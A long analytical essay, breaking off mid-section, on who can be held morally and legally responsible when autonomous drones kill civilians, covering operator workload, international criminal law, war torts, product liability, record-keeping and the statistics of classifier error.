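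In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review for a Dutch project on drone swarms, Longo (2026) writes that blame tends to land on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation states who answers for what. His review is selective and doesn't count cases, so it cannot show how often this happens. In 2007, Sparrow already thought armies would end up holding commanding officers responsible for things they couldn't control. This would be unfair to the officers, but armies would do it because not doing so would be unfair to the dead. He also saw that having a person approve each attack would not fully solve the problem. A fighter pilot who sees only icons that a computer has marked as friend or foe depends on the computer even when he fires the missile himself.

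Suppose one operator supervises fifty drones and has to approve every attack. If each drone proposes one target every ten minutes, he gets 300 proposals an hour, which leaves twelve seconds for each. In that time he has to look at a picture that may already be two or three seconds old, decide whether a truck in it is military, check for people beside it and answer.

If one proposal in a hundred is wrong, the operator has to catch three mistakes an hour among 297 correct proposals. If he spends a minute on one doubtful truck, five more proposals arrive in the meantime. They will also arrive unevenly. When ten drones find the same convoy within half a minute, he has three seconds for each proposal. He could give every proposal a full minute only if he supervised no more than ten drones.

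When one of these drones destroys the bakery truck, a human will be on record as having approved the attack, but that operator will have had little of the control that Matthias requires for responsibility. Matthias noted that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them, and both may be true here. Longo describes operators who keep formal responsibility but lose any practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

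The operator still bears some responsibility, because he could refuse every proposal he has no time to check, or tell his superiors that the pace is impossible. How free he is to refuse in practice depends on how others have arranged his work. If a proposal lapses when he doesn't answer, he can let the doubtful ones go. He has much less freedom if the drone attacks unless he objects, or if his commander complains about every missed target.

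Whoever decided to give one operator fifty drones could have calculated beforehand how little time that left for each one. That person is responsible for an approval that was bound to be meaningless, and so are the superiors who knew about it. The case therefore has no responsibility gap, although it appears to have one. Punishing the operator is unjust and makes the matter look closed before anyone has asked who set the pace.

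### When a gap remains

Someone is morally responsible for the driver's death if anyone could have foreseen the error, was negligent, or had accepted the risk beforehand.

Whether anyone could foresee an error depends on how the error is described. Anyone who knows how classifiers work could have predicted that some drone would eventually hit a civilian truck, even though nobody could have predicted that this drone would hit this truck at ten past two. Being able to foresee the general kind of harm is enough to make a drunk driver responsible, and it should be enough here. An error is unforeseeable in the relevant sense only if it is of a new kind, such as one caused by a chip fault that no inspection at the time could have found.

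Negligence includes skipping the tests, lowering the threshold without checking the effect, launching over a road full of civilian traffic, or giving one operator fifty drones. It also limits the excuse of ignorance, so a ministry that never measured how often its drones confuse civilian trucks with military ones cannot plead that it didn't know.

Someone who accepted the risk of a wrongful killing beforehand can be responsible for it even when the error itself was nobody's fault. A commander or official who approves a weapon with a known rate of wrongful attacks answers for that decision, as he would if he had signed a formal acceptance of the remaining risk. He is responsible but not to blame if the rate was justified.

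Everyone knows that classifiers make mistakes, so the three conditions will rarely all hold for present drones. If one of the soldiers near Chasiv Yar had been trying to surrender, whoever ordered the launch, knowing that the drones would attack anything they found, would be responsible for his death. The people who sent drones to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia could likewise expect bystanders to die. Gaps in responsibility would be easier to find with machines that form their own aims, like the one Sparrow imagined. But an army that sent out such a machine with no idea what it would do would probably be negligent.

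Much more often, someone will be responsible but nobody will be able to show who. To find out, the driver's widow would have to learn which target profile the crew had loaded, what the threshold was and who had approved it, and the drone's own copy of the settings probably burned with the truck.

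## Who can be made to answer in law, and with what evidence

A court needs a rule that somebody broke and evidence that they broke it. Suppose a battalion commander orders a crew to send an autonomous drone into an area where enemy infantry travel in troop carriers. Forty minutes after launch, its software classifies a civilian bus as a troop carrier, and the drone kills ten passengers. Nobody in the unit wanted to kill civilians, and nobody saw the bus. According to the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, the lawyer Marta Bo has examined a similar case, in which a weapon programmed to attack tanks hits a bus full of civilians.

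The passengers' relatives might want a court to convict the crew or the commander. They might also seek compensation from the state that deployed the drone or the company that made it.

### What the crew and the commander knew

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes under a 1998 treaty, the *Rome Statute*. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, Article 30 allows a conviction only if the accused acted "with intent and knowledge". For a consequence such as a death, intent means that the accused wanted to cause it or was aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events".

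The obvious charge, intentionally attacking civilians, would probably fail because, although the crew meant to launch the drone, they meant it to hit troop carriers. It would fail for the same reason against the operator of a piloted drone who honestly mistook the bus for a troop carrier. Another possible charge is launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but the crew did not expect to harm any civilians.

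Prosecutors would have an easier case if recklessness were enough. A reckless person knows that his act may cause harm and goes ahead anyway. Lawyers have disputed whether Article 30 covers *dolus eventualis*, a similar state of mind in which the accused foresees possible harm and accepts it. In the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, a chamber of the court ruled in January 2007 that it does, as Badar (2009) recounts in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*. In September 2008 the same chamber avoided relying on the idea in another Congolese case. Later judgments have taken the stricter view that Article 30 does not cover it.

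The dispute matters for autonomous weapons because their risk is often expressed as an error rate. Suppose the army found in tests that the software mistakes one civilian bus in 200 for a troop carrier, and that 40 buses use the road while the drone is searching. If the errors are independent, the chance that it will misclassify at least one bus is about 18 percent (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). A commander who knows these figures and launches anyway may be reckless. But he isn't aware that he will kill bus passengers in the ordinary course of events, because there is about an 82 percent chance that the drone will misclassify none of the buses.

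His superior may be in a worse legal position. Across thirty such launches, the chance of at least one misclassified bus rises above 99 percent, so whoever plans the whole series knows that the drones will almost certainly attack a bus. A prosecutor could argue that this planner meets even the strict test. But the same argument would apply to anyone who plans a long artillery campaign knowing that some shells will kill civilians, and the law does not make him a war criminal for that alone.

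Bo doubts that a lower standard would help much. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she finds that even *dolus eventualis* could be too demanding in most situations where people and machines select targets together, partly because the machine changes what the people know. That standard requires a person to accept a known risk, and a crew that knows only that the software usually works may never have thought about the risk to buses. This gives armies a reason not to test their software on buses, because their officers have a better defence if they don't.

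National courts can also try war crimes, and some apply the First Additional Protocol, which prohibits attacking civilians "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol treats recklessness as wilful, but not ordinary negligence. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that the crime under the Protocol requires death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute punishes the attack itself.

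That difference could decide the case of an operator who has a working link, sees the bus on his screen and does nothing to stop the attack. Failing to act seems to count as committing a crime only if the law defines the crime by its result, so a court could convict him more easily under the Protocol. If the drone had no link, he could not have stopped it, and the court would have to judge the decision to launch.

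Some lawyers would accept negligence as grounds for a war crime conviction, which would require only that a careful person would have foreseen the harm. In 1921 a German court in Leipzig convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he mistook for an order to kill enemy wounded. The main objection is that careless accidents are common in war. If negligence with a drone were a war crime, negligence with a mortar would seem to be one too, and a rule that made most commanders war criminals would weaken the stigma of the term.

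### Command responsibility without a human subordinate

A commander can also be guilty because of what his subordinates did. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, a military commander is criminally responsible if:

- forces under his effective command and control committed a crime because he failed to control them properly;
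- he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it;
- he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

Command responsibility looks promising as a basis for prosecuting a commander over the bus attack because "should have known" is a much lower standard than intent and knowledge. The main obstacle is that the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that a robot cannot have the mental state a crime requires, so there is no crime that its commander could have failed to prevent.

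The concept of control also fits drones poorly. A commander controls soldiers through training, orders and punishment, but punishing a drone is pointless, and he cannot recall one without a communications link. He can, however, ground every other drone with the same software, which serves part of the purpose of discipline.

It is also unclear when a commander "should have known". Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper about autonomous cyber weapons, that knowing what a system could do may not be enough to show this. In the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal required information that put the superior on notice of crimes, and wrote that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". Article 28 sets a broader standard than the tribunal's, so the question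 remains open at the International Criminal Court.

A commander gets no warning from a drone without a communications link before it strikes. But if another drone of the same type had hit a bus a week earlier, the commander would have had some warning, because drones with identical software are likely to repeat each other's errors. One soldier's crime is much weaker evidence of what the next soldier will do.

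Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that developers, procurement officers and operators could also count as commanders. They would also treat a system as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that people who knowingly relied on it in ways that made unlawful outcomes more likely would be liable as accessories. They write mainly about Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military has used to propose targets in Gaza.

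Scharf and Bazzy think judges could treat a program as a subordinate without entirely new rules. That is doubtful at the International Criminal Court, because Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and forbids them to extend a definition by analogy, and calling a program a subordinate is an analogy. It would be more honest for legislatures to create an offence of launching an autonomous weapon without reasonable precautions.

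In *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako writes that command responsibility fails when lawyers apply it to autonomous weapons, but later calls it a key mechanism for holding commanders liable for serious, foreseeable defects. The two claims are compatible only if the doctrine changes to cover machines.

The doctrine still applies between a human superior and human subordinates. If the crew knew that buses used the road, and a court found their launch reckless enough to be a crime, a superior who had tolerated such launches could be held responsible for it.

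### The state and the idea of war torts

It is easier to establish whose drone it was. Under the international rules on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, counts as the state's own. Mako thinks a weapon's behaviour is hard to attribute to the state when it is unpredictable. Malik and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that once a state's own forces field a weapon, it doesn't matter who or what carried out the attack. A court would need proof of the state's effective control over the operation only if a militia or another outside group had launched the drone.

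*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) similarly argues that military AI raises no unique issues under this body of law. According to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), UN work on autonomous weapons reaffirms that states are responsible for the AI they deploy.

The relatives must also show that the state broke a rule. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack on civilians is unlawful if the attacker made an honest and reasonable mistake. If such an attack is lawful, the state can defend itself by showing that it tested the software, chose the area carefully and had no reason to expect a bus. The relatives would then have no right to compensation, even if everyone agreed that the drone belonged to the state.

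In *War Torts* (2022), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict. A tort is a civil wrong, for which the responsible party owes compensation rather than a prison sentence. An earlier version of her proposal dealt specifically with autonomous weapons. It would have made states strictly liable for what the weapons did, so victims would not have had to prove that anyone was at fault.

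Domestic law often holds keepers of dangerous animals strictly liable, partly to discourage people from keeping them. If liability depends on negligence, a state that takes proper care pays nothing, however many drones it launches. Under strict liability, every launch adds to the compensation it can expect to pay. Suppose compensation is $200,000 per death and each misclassified bus means ten deaths. If a launch has an 18 percent chance of such an error, the expected compensation is about $360,000, roughly 800 times the price of a $448 drone.

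One objection to war torts is that they put a price on killing, which a rich state might be willing to pay. Crootof intends them to exist alongside war crimes, so prosecutors would still handle deliberate attacks. States might also be more willing to pay if paying did not mean admitting guilt. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for a fighter, killing 290 people. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but never admitted fault.

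Finding a court is the more serious problem, because foreign states are usually immune from such claims. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) describes this immunity as nearly blanket in warfare and argues that it rests on policy rather than legal necessity. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction, and the United States, Russia, China and France have not given general consent. The states that launch the most drones also have the least reason to create the separate tribunal that war torts would probably need.

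### The company that made the drone

The drone's maker is not a state and may have enough money to pay damages. According to a post on the legal blog Rethinking SLIC, programmers and manufacturers can be liable in tort without the mental element that criminal law requires. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective product. The defect might be in the design, such as training data without any buses, in the individual drone, such as a crooked lens, or in the instructions, such as a manual that doesn't mention errors at dusk.

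The relatives would still have to prove that the weapon was defective, and the fact that it killed the wrong people would not be enough. An error rate of one in 200 buses might count as a defect if a feasible design would have achieved one in 20,000, but not if every comparable system did worse.

In the United States, two defences might stop the case before a court reached that question. One comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not get out through the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

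The other defence gives contractors the government's own immunity for combat activities in wartime. Relatives of people who died on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against, even if the attack is a mistake. The same reasoning would largely apply to the passengers on the bus.

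A company that had hidden test results about buses could not rely on *Boyle*, because it had failed to warn the government. It might still invoke the combat defence, although lawyers dispute how far that protects contractors. It is also less clear whether *Boyle* would cover a weapon such as the American-made Hornet when Ukraine uses it, because the US government may never have approved its specifications. If the drone was a Molniya running free recognition software, nobody may have sold the software.

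The argument for protecting contractors from lawsuits is that judges are badly placed to second-guess how much risk a weapon should carry, and that companies would add the cost of lawsuits to their prices. But this argument depends on the government answering for the risks it approves, because if the government is immune too, the victims' relatives have nobody to sue.

### The Kabul strike

People in full control of a drone can also kill civilians without anyone being punished. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American crew fired a missile at a white Toyota. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, but the crew believed he was preparing another attack for the Islamic State. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, including seven children. Scharf and Bazzy attribute the misidentification to overreliance on data.

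The Pentagon acknowledged on 17 September that the strike had been a tragic mistake. The Air Force's inspector general reported in November that he had found no violation of law, including the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. The video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, though he said the child was easy to miss. In December, the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

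Impunity for honest mistakes is therefore much older than autonomous weapons. Crootof calls it a gap built into the law of armed conflict. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, also objects to setting human error against machine error. It argues that targeting mistakes probably come from a series of linked errors by both, and that accountability should cover the whole system. The Kabul case fits this reasonably well, since the crew worked with sensors, intelligence reports and other people's interpretations.

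However, the Kabul inquiry could question people about what they thought they had seen and compare their answers with the video. In the bus case, nobody saw anything, so an investigator would learn why the crew launched the drone but not why the drone attacked.

Autonomous weapons could also make a deliberate crime look like a mistake. When an operator steers a drone into a bus he can see, the video may help prove his intent. A commander who wants to attack buses with autonomous drones could have somebody add the shape of a bus to the target profile, or lower the match threshold until the software identifies buses as troop carriers. He could then blame the software, and his victims would need the settings to prove otherwise.

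### What an inquiry would need

The table lists the main records for the bus case and where an investigator might find them.

| Record | What it could show | Piloted drone | Autonomous drone without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch order | Who sent the drone, where, for how long and why | At headquarters | At headquarters, if anyone wrote it down |
| Target profile and threshold | Whether the settings made an attack on a bus likely | Usually not applicable | On the drone, and on the ground if the crew kept a copy |
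| Software version and test results | Whether anyone knew that it confused buses with troop carriers | Less important, because the operator identifies the target | With the maker or the ministry |
| Video | What the vehicle looked like and who was near it | On the ground, if the crew recorded the feed | On the drone, if at all |
| Flight and decision log | When the drone chose the bus, and with what score | Partly in the operator's equipment | On the drone, if at all |

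Records stored only on the drone rarely survive a successful attack. Mako warns in Small Wars Journal that the lack of logs and video makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

The missing link to the drone explains only part of this loss, because a crew could store the order, the profile, the threshold and an exact copy of the software on the ground before every launch. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from these files, would reveal any later changes.

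With the stored copy, investigators could run the software on pictures of the same model of bus from many angles and in similar light. If it usually scored the bus above the threshold as a troop carrier, the error was systematic, and they could ask why nobody had tested it on buses. If it almost never did, they would look for something unusual, such as mud on the lens, luggage on the roof or different software on the drone. These tests could show how the software tends to classify the bus, but not what images it received that morning.

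To preserve that as well, the drone could send one picture and its score in a short burst just before impact. The signal would come from the drone, so it need not reveal the crew's position, though jamming might block it. A recorder that survived the explosion would be more reliable, but it would add weight and cost, and the enemy might find it first.

The relatives would also need access to the records, but Mako points out that the system's design and training data may be classified. For autonomous cyber weapons, Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising a deployment. The committee could hold a closed session to question the officials who reviewed the system, and could publish a redacted summary. Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such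 a notice today. Even a committee with that power would answer to its own country's voters, and the people on the bus may have been citizens of the enemy state.

### Carey's map

Michael Carey's proposal for the Lieber Institute would create many of these records automatically. Commanders would answer for two choices they make before launch, when they have enough time and information, instead of approving each attack.

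They would first choose a program, which sets the classes of target a drone may attack, the rules it follows and how much autonomy it has. Carey cites a version by David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, in which commanders weight the considerations in a law-of-war checklist and the system logs who set the weights.

Carey doesn't think the program is enough by itself. In one flight, an attack drone may cross an inhabited village, a friendly platoon's position and empty enemy territory. A program cautious enough for the village would leave most of the drone's autonomy unused elsewhere, and changing the program in flight would require the communications link that jamming has cut.

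He therefore adds a map on which commanders divide the area into cells and give each one a risk classification and a ceiling on autonomy for a limited time. Each drone has a certified rating for how far commanders can trust it to carry out a given program. In a low-risk cell, one with no civilians or friendly forces, a suitably rated drone may choose and attack targets of a defined class. In a cell with a hospital, only drones with a higher rating may do so, and a human must control the others directly.

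The crew loads the map before launch. Even under jamming, the drone changes mode when it crosses a boundary or at a set time, and it falls back to its most restrictive mode when the time runs out. A drone's estimate of its position drifts without satellite navigation, so Carey would not certify a drone for autonomous operation in a cell where it might be too far off course. Armies already use kill boxes and no-fire areas to limit attacks by place and time, so the paperwork would be familiar.

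"Every boundary has an author, a rating, a timestamp, and an expiry," Carey writes. After the attack on the bus, investigators would ask whether the boundary's author classified the cell correctly, whether the drone deserved its rating, and whether military need justified the designation. The records needed to answer these questions would survive the explosion if the army stored them on the ground.

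If the bus ran every morning at ten and the officer had marked the cell as free of civilians, investigators would know from the map who made the error and when. If he knew about the bus, the false classification would be strong evidence against him, although a prosecutor might still struggle to prove he knew the drone would attack the bus. If he never checked, he was negligent, and Article 30 would probably protect him from a war-crimes conviction. The army could still discipline him, and the state would find it harder to call the attack a reasonable mistake.

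The map is less useful if the bus arrived after the officer classified the cell. Suppose he finds no civilians at nine o'clock and opens the cell to autonomous attacks until ten. At half past nine, shelling begins in a village five kilometres away and people flee by bus. The drone attacks the bus a few minutes after it enters the cell, killing ten civilians. The officer may still have had good evidence for his classification, an honestly certified drone and a sound military reason.

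The officer could have set a shorter window for the classification. A bus travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in five minutes, so an officer can rely on the classification of a cell five kilometres from a village for only about five minutes after it was last observed, unless soldiers have closed the road. The drones in the reported test near Chasiv Yar took about ten minutes to reach their search area, so a five-minute classification would have expired before they arrived. Longer windows are easier to defend far from any civilians.

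Carey admits that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work". He expects software to draft the maps eventually, with people making the final decisions. That arrangement could bring back the hurried approvals he criticises. If 100 cells each need a new classification every five minutes, an officer has to make a decision every three seconds. Carey would answer that commanders can choose larger cells and longer windows, but those give a bus more room and time to enter.

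The law of armed conflict also requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Without a link to the drone, nobody can find this out in time. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the chair of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons asked states in an April 2026 summary to keep these weapons within a defined perimeter, fix their mission parameters and ensure that people can deactivate them in time. Carey's map meets the request for a perimeter and could fix the parameters too. But on a drone without a link, the clock is the only means of deactivation, and it works at a set time whether or not a bus appears.

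A more cautious commander could use the program to make up for the weakness of the map. Wherever civilians might arrive before the window closes, he could limit the drone to targets that look very unlike civilian vehicles, such as tanks. The drone would miss some troop carriers but would be less likely to attack a bus. An inquiry could then ask the officer who allowed attacks on troop carriers why he needed to allow them there. If he had a good answer, the relatives' best hope of compensation as a legal right would be a war torts scheme, which no state has yet agreed to.

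## Whether engineering can remove the risk of wrongful killing

Developers could make drones less likely to attack buses by adding pictures of buses to the training data, fitting a sharper camera and raising the confidence threshold. Each of these steps would probably save lives, but there is a general argument that no such work can reduce wrongful killings to zero once an army uses autonomous weapons widely.

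1. Any classifier sometimes errs.
2. Tests limit the likely error rate only for the conditions in which developers ran them.
3. War changes those conditions, and the enemy changes them on purpose.
4. Wide use turns even a small error rate into a number of actual errors.
5. An army that uses autonomous weapons widely should therefore expect some wrongful killings.

Engineers use the term residual risk for whatever risk remains after all the chosen safety measures.

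The first premise is hard to dispute for software that judges by appearance. Some bakery trucks look more like army trucks than some army trucks do, so no threshold separates the two groups completely. No army would buy a drone that never attacked, even though it would produce no false positives (harmless things the software classifies as targets).

This conclusion applies to drones that search roads and towns, since a drone that mistakes a rock for a tank in an empty field kills nobody. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, thinks that armed forces could already use autonomous weapons lawfully in some places without civilians, such as under the sea.

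### How small rates add up

Let p be the chance that an attack hits something other than a lawful target, and N the number of attacks. The expected number of wrongful attacks is Np. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If, for illustration, each attack has a 0.001 probability of being wrongful, an army that makes 10,000 attacks should expect ten wrongful ones, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99 percent. That chance passes one half after 693 attacks. Ten thousand attacks is realistic, since Ukraine reportedly used more than that many Hornets in three months.

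If engineers cut p to 0.0001, the expected number of wrongful attacks falls from ten to one, but there is still a 63 percent chance of at least one. The argument doesn't show that better engineering is pointless, because nine fewer wrongful attacks on average is a large gain.

An error rate of one in a thousand may also be much harder to reach than it sounds, because manufacturers tend to measure a different rate. They can show the software pictures of civilian vehicles and count how many it mistakes for targets. That rate can be low even when a large share of attacks are wrong.

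Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the roads that the drones search, and 20 of them are military. The software detects 95 percent of the military vehicles, or 19, and mistakes 1 percent of the 980 civilian vehicles, or about 10, for targets. The drones therefore attack about 29 vehicles, and about one in three of those attacks is wrong, even though the software classifies 99 percent of civilian vehicles correctly.

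The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of military vehicles in the traffic. The same software gives very different results on different roads:

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 84% |

A drone that performs well near the front, where most traffic is military, may do badly with the same software on a road 50 kilometres behind the front.

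The army could raise the threshold. If this cut false positives to 0.1 percent and detections to 70 percent, the drones on the middle road would hit 14 military vehicles and one civilian one. They would spare nine civilian vehicles but miss five more military ones. That seems an easy choice to an outsider, but it may not to a commander short of shells and soldiers. For only one in a thousand attacks on that road to be wrong, without any loss of detections, the software could mistake only about one in 50,000 civilian vehicles for a military one.

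### What a test can prove

A clean test record doesn't show that a weapon never fails. A weapon with a true error rate of 0.001 has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 independent trials without an error. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.001, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error, because a weapon with that rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing them all (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). If one error occurs, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

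Ukraine's test of terminal guidance in September 2026 gave each company at most three attempts. Even three hits would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate was below 63 percent. Three attempts may have been enough to test steering, where a miss usually just wastes a drone, but a test of target selection would have to be much larger. For a road where 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, the software would have to assess roughly 150,000 civilian vehicles without mistaking any for a target to support a claim that at most one attack in a thousand would be wrong.

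The trials also have to represent the conditions in which the drone will be used. If testers fly a drone past the same truck 3,000 times on a sunny afternoon, they learn very little about how it will respond to buses at dusk. Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical, but the results may not hold on real roads. Each software update may also introduce new errors, which makes earlier trials weaker evidence of how the drone will perform.

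The stated aim of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, not to eliminate them. The directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", and monitoring to detect when a change in the weapon or its surroundings makes new tests necessary. Senior officials must review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved.

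### Unfamiliar ground and a clever enemy

Image-recognition accuracy can drop sharply when conditions change. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern image-recognition network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in radar images. The network named the right type 96.8 percent of the time in new images from the places where it had trained, but 22.8 percent of the time in images from unfamiliar, more cluttered places.

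To find out why, Shaya blanked out parts of the pictures. In an easier test with familiar places, a network given only the background still identified the right vehicle type 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. It had learned which vehicles appeared against which backgrounds. In the unfamiliar places these associations lowered accuracy, which rose from 22.8 to 30.8 percent when Shaya trained and tested the network on the vehicle alone. A second network, which its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more.

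The radar's angle also affected accuracy. With the same amount of training data, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. Shaya also trained the network on most vehicle types at the test angle but on a few only from 45 degrees away. It identified those few correctly 9 percent of the time and mostly misclassified them as one of the types it had been trained on at the test angle. An army could easily face this problem, because it will have many images of its enemy's common trucks and few of local farmers' vehicles.

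These figures are not rates of wrongful attack. They come from one researcher's work with radar, whereas most small drones use cameras, and telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a tank from a car. But the older set of pictures that Shaya used shows ten types of military vehicle. The network scored 99.1 percent on it with the whole picture and 73.3 percent with the vehicle blanked out. The first score alone would not have shown a developer that the network could often identify the vehicle from the rest of the picture.

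In *ARMOR* (2026), a study of software that finds objects in aerial pictures, simulated bad weather, by contrast, lowered the confidence scores of all the models compared. Deliberate interference with the picture lowered them further, cutting an undefended model's average score in bad weather from 0.47 to 0.23. With a fixed threshold, lower scores for real targets mainly make a drone miss them, so bad weather might save some lives. The danger is that a commander whose drones keep missing tanks in the rain will lower the threshold and forget to raise it when the rain stops.

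A cautious designer might want the drone to detect unfamiliar conditions and hold its fire. Such detectors exist and are worth having, but *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) says it is often unrealistic to assume that a single threshold can perfectly separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The detector is also a classifier, so the first premise applies to it too.

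*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change, from concept shift, where the inputs stay the same but the right label changes. Snow on the road is a covariate shift, and developers can prepare for it by training the system on pictures of snow. If enemy soldiers start travelling in white vans, that is a concept shift, and more pictures of the vans won't help because they look the same as before.

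An enemy has good reason to cause both kinds of change. He can hide tanks under branches, build decoys and put patterns on vehicles. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, describe patterns that make a detector overlook a tank or take it for something harmless. A drone that destroys a decoy only wastes its warhead. These measures harm civilians indirectly, through the attacker's response. If tanks start to look like farm machinery, the attacker has to let some tanks go or include farm machinery in the target profile.

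An enemy might also want the drone to kill the wrong people. In June 2026 the American senator Ruben Gallego warned the defence secretary in a letter that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly forces or local civilians, so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to the United States (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). The letter gives no example of anyone attempting this. But weapons always face someone who is trying to make them fail, which nuclear plants and airliners seldom do. Past accident rates are therefore a poor guide to the next month's if the enemy has been looking for a weakness.

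### When every drone makes the same mistake

The formula for the chance of at least one error assumes that errors are independent, like rolls of a die. Errors by drones that run the same software are not independent, because the drones tend to make the same errors until someone discovers the fault.

Errors that share a cause come in clusters, even if the average number stays the same. Suppose again that an army makes 10,000 attacks and expects ten errors. If the errors are independent, it will almost always see some, and almost never more than 20. Now suppose that the software works perfectly except in thick smoke from a burning refinery, that a campaign has a one in ten chance of including such a day, and that the drones will attack 100 civilian vehicles on that day. The average is still ten, but nine campaigns out of ten will have no errors, and the army's confidence in the drones will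 be highest just before the day they fail. Testers would miss the flaw unless they thought to test for a refinery fire.

Scharre considers this the main difference between autonomous weapons and people. He writes that one soldier's mistake can kill many people, but that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. He is right about the contrast, though people are less independent than he suggests, because soldiers who share a bad map, a false intelligence report or a training course can make the same mistake.

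Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction fixes the same error in every drone. An army can't retrain 10,000 operators overnight, but it may be able to update its drones' software that quickly. It has to learn of the error first, however, and drones without a communications link can't send back a record of what happened.

The harm also depends on how much a weapon can do before anyone stops it. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked. The Harpy, which searches for radars by itself, can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours. Even with identical recognition software, the Harpy would have more time and space to find a wrong target. It can still hit only one, since it destroys itself. A reusable drone with several missiles could repeat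 the mistake until it ran out of them. The cheap one-way drones in Ukraine can also hit only one target each, but crews launch so many that this limit gives little protection.

Wilson and Donnelly, whose paper relies heavily on press reports, say that Ukraine has fitted tens of thousands of drones with guidance kits, including 33,000 of a single make. An operator still marks the target for these drones, so a flaw shared by the kits would mostly cause drones to miss or drift onto something nearby. If an update allowed the same kits to select targets, a flaw in the recognition software could spread to all of them at once.

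### Normal accidents and the Patriot

Some accidents aren't caused by a single faulty part. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will sooner or later have accidents that nobody could have predicted, and called these "normal accidents". A system is prone to them when its parts interact in complex ways that its operators don't fully understand, and are so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

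Perrow's standard example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve opened correctly but failed to close, and its warning light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one. Each fault was small and preventable. The accident came from what Perrow described as "the interaction of multiple failures that are not in a direct operational sequence".

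In 2016 Scharre applied the theory to autonomous weapons, using the American Patriot air-defence system as his military example. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

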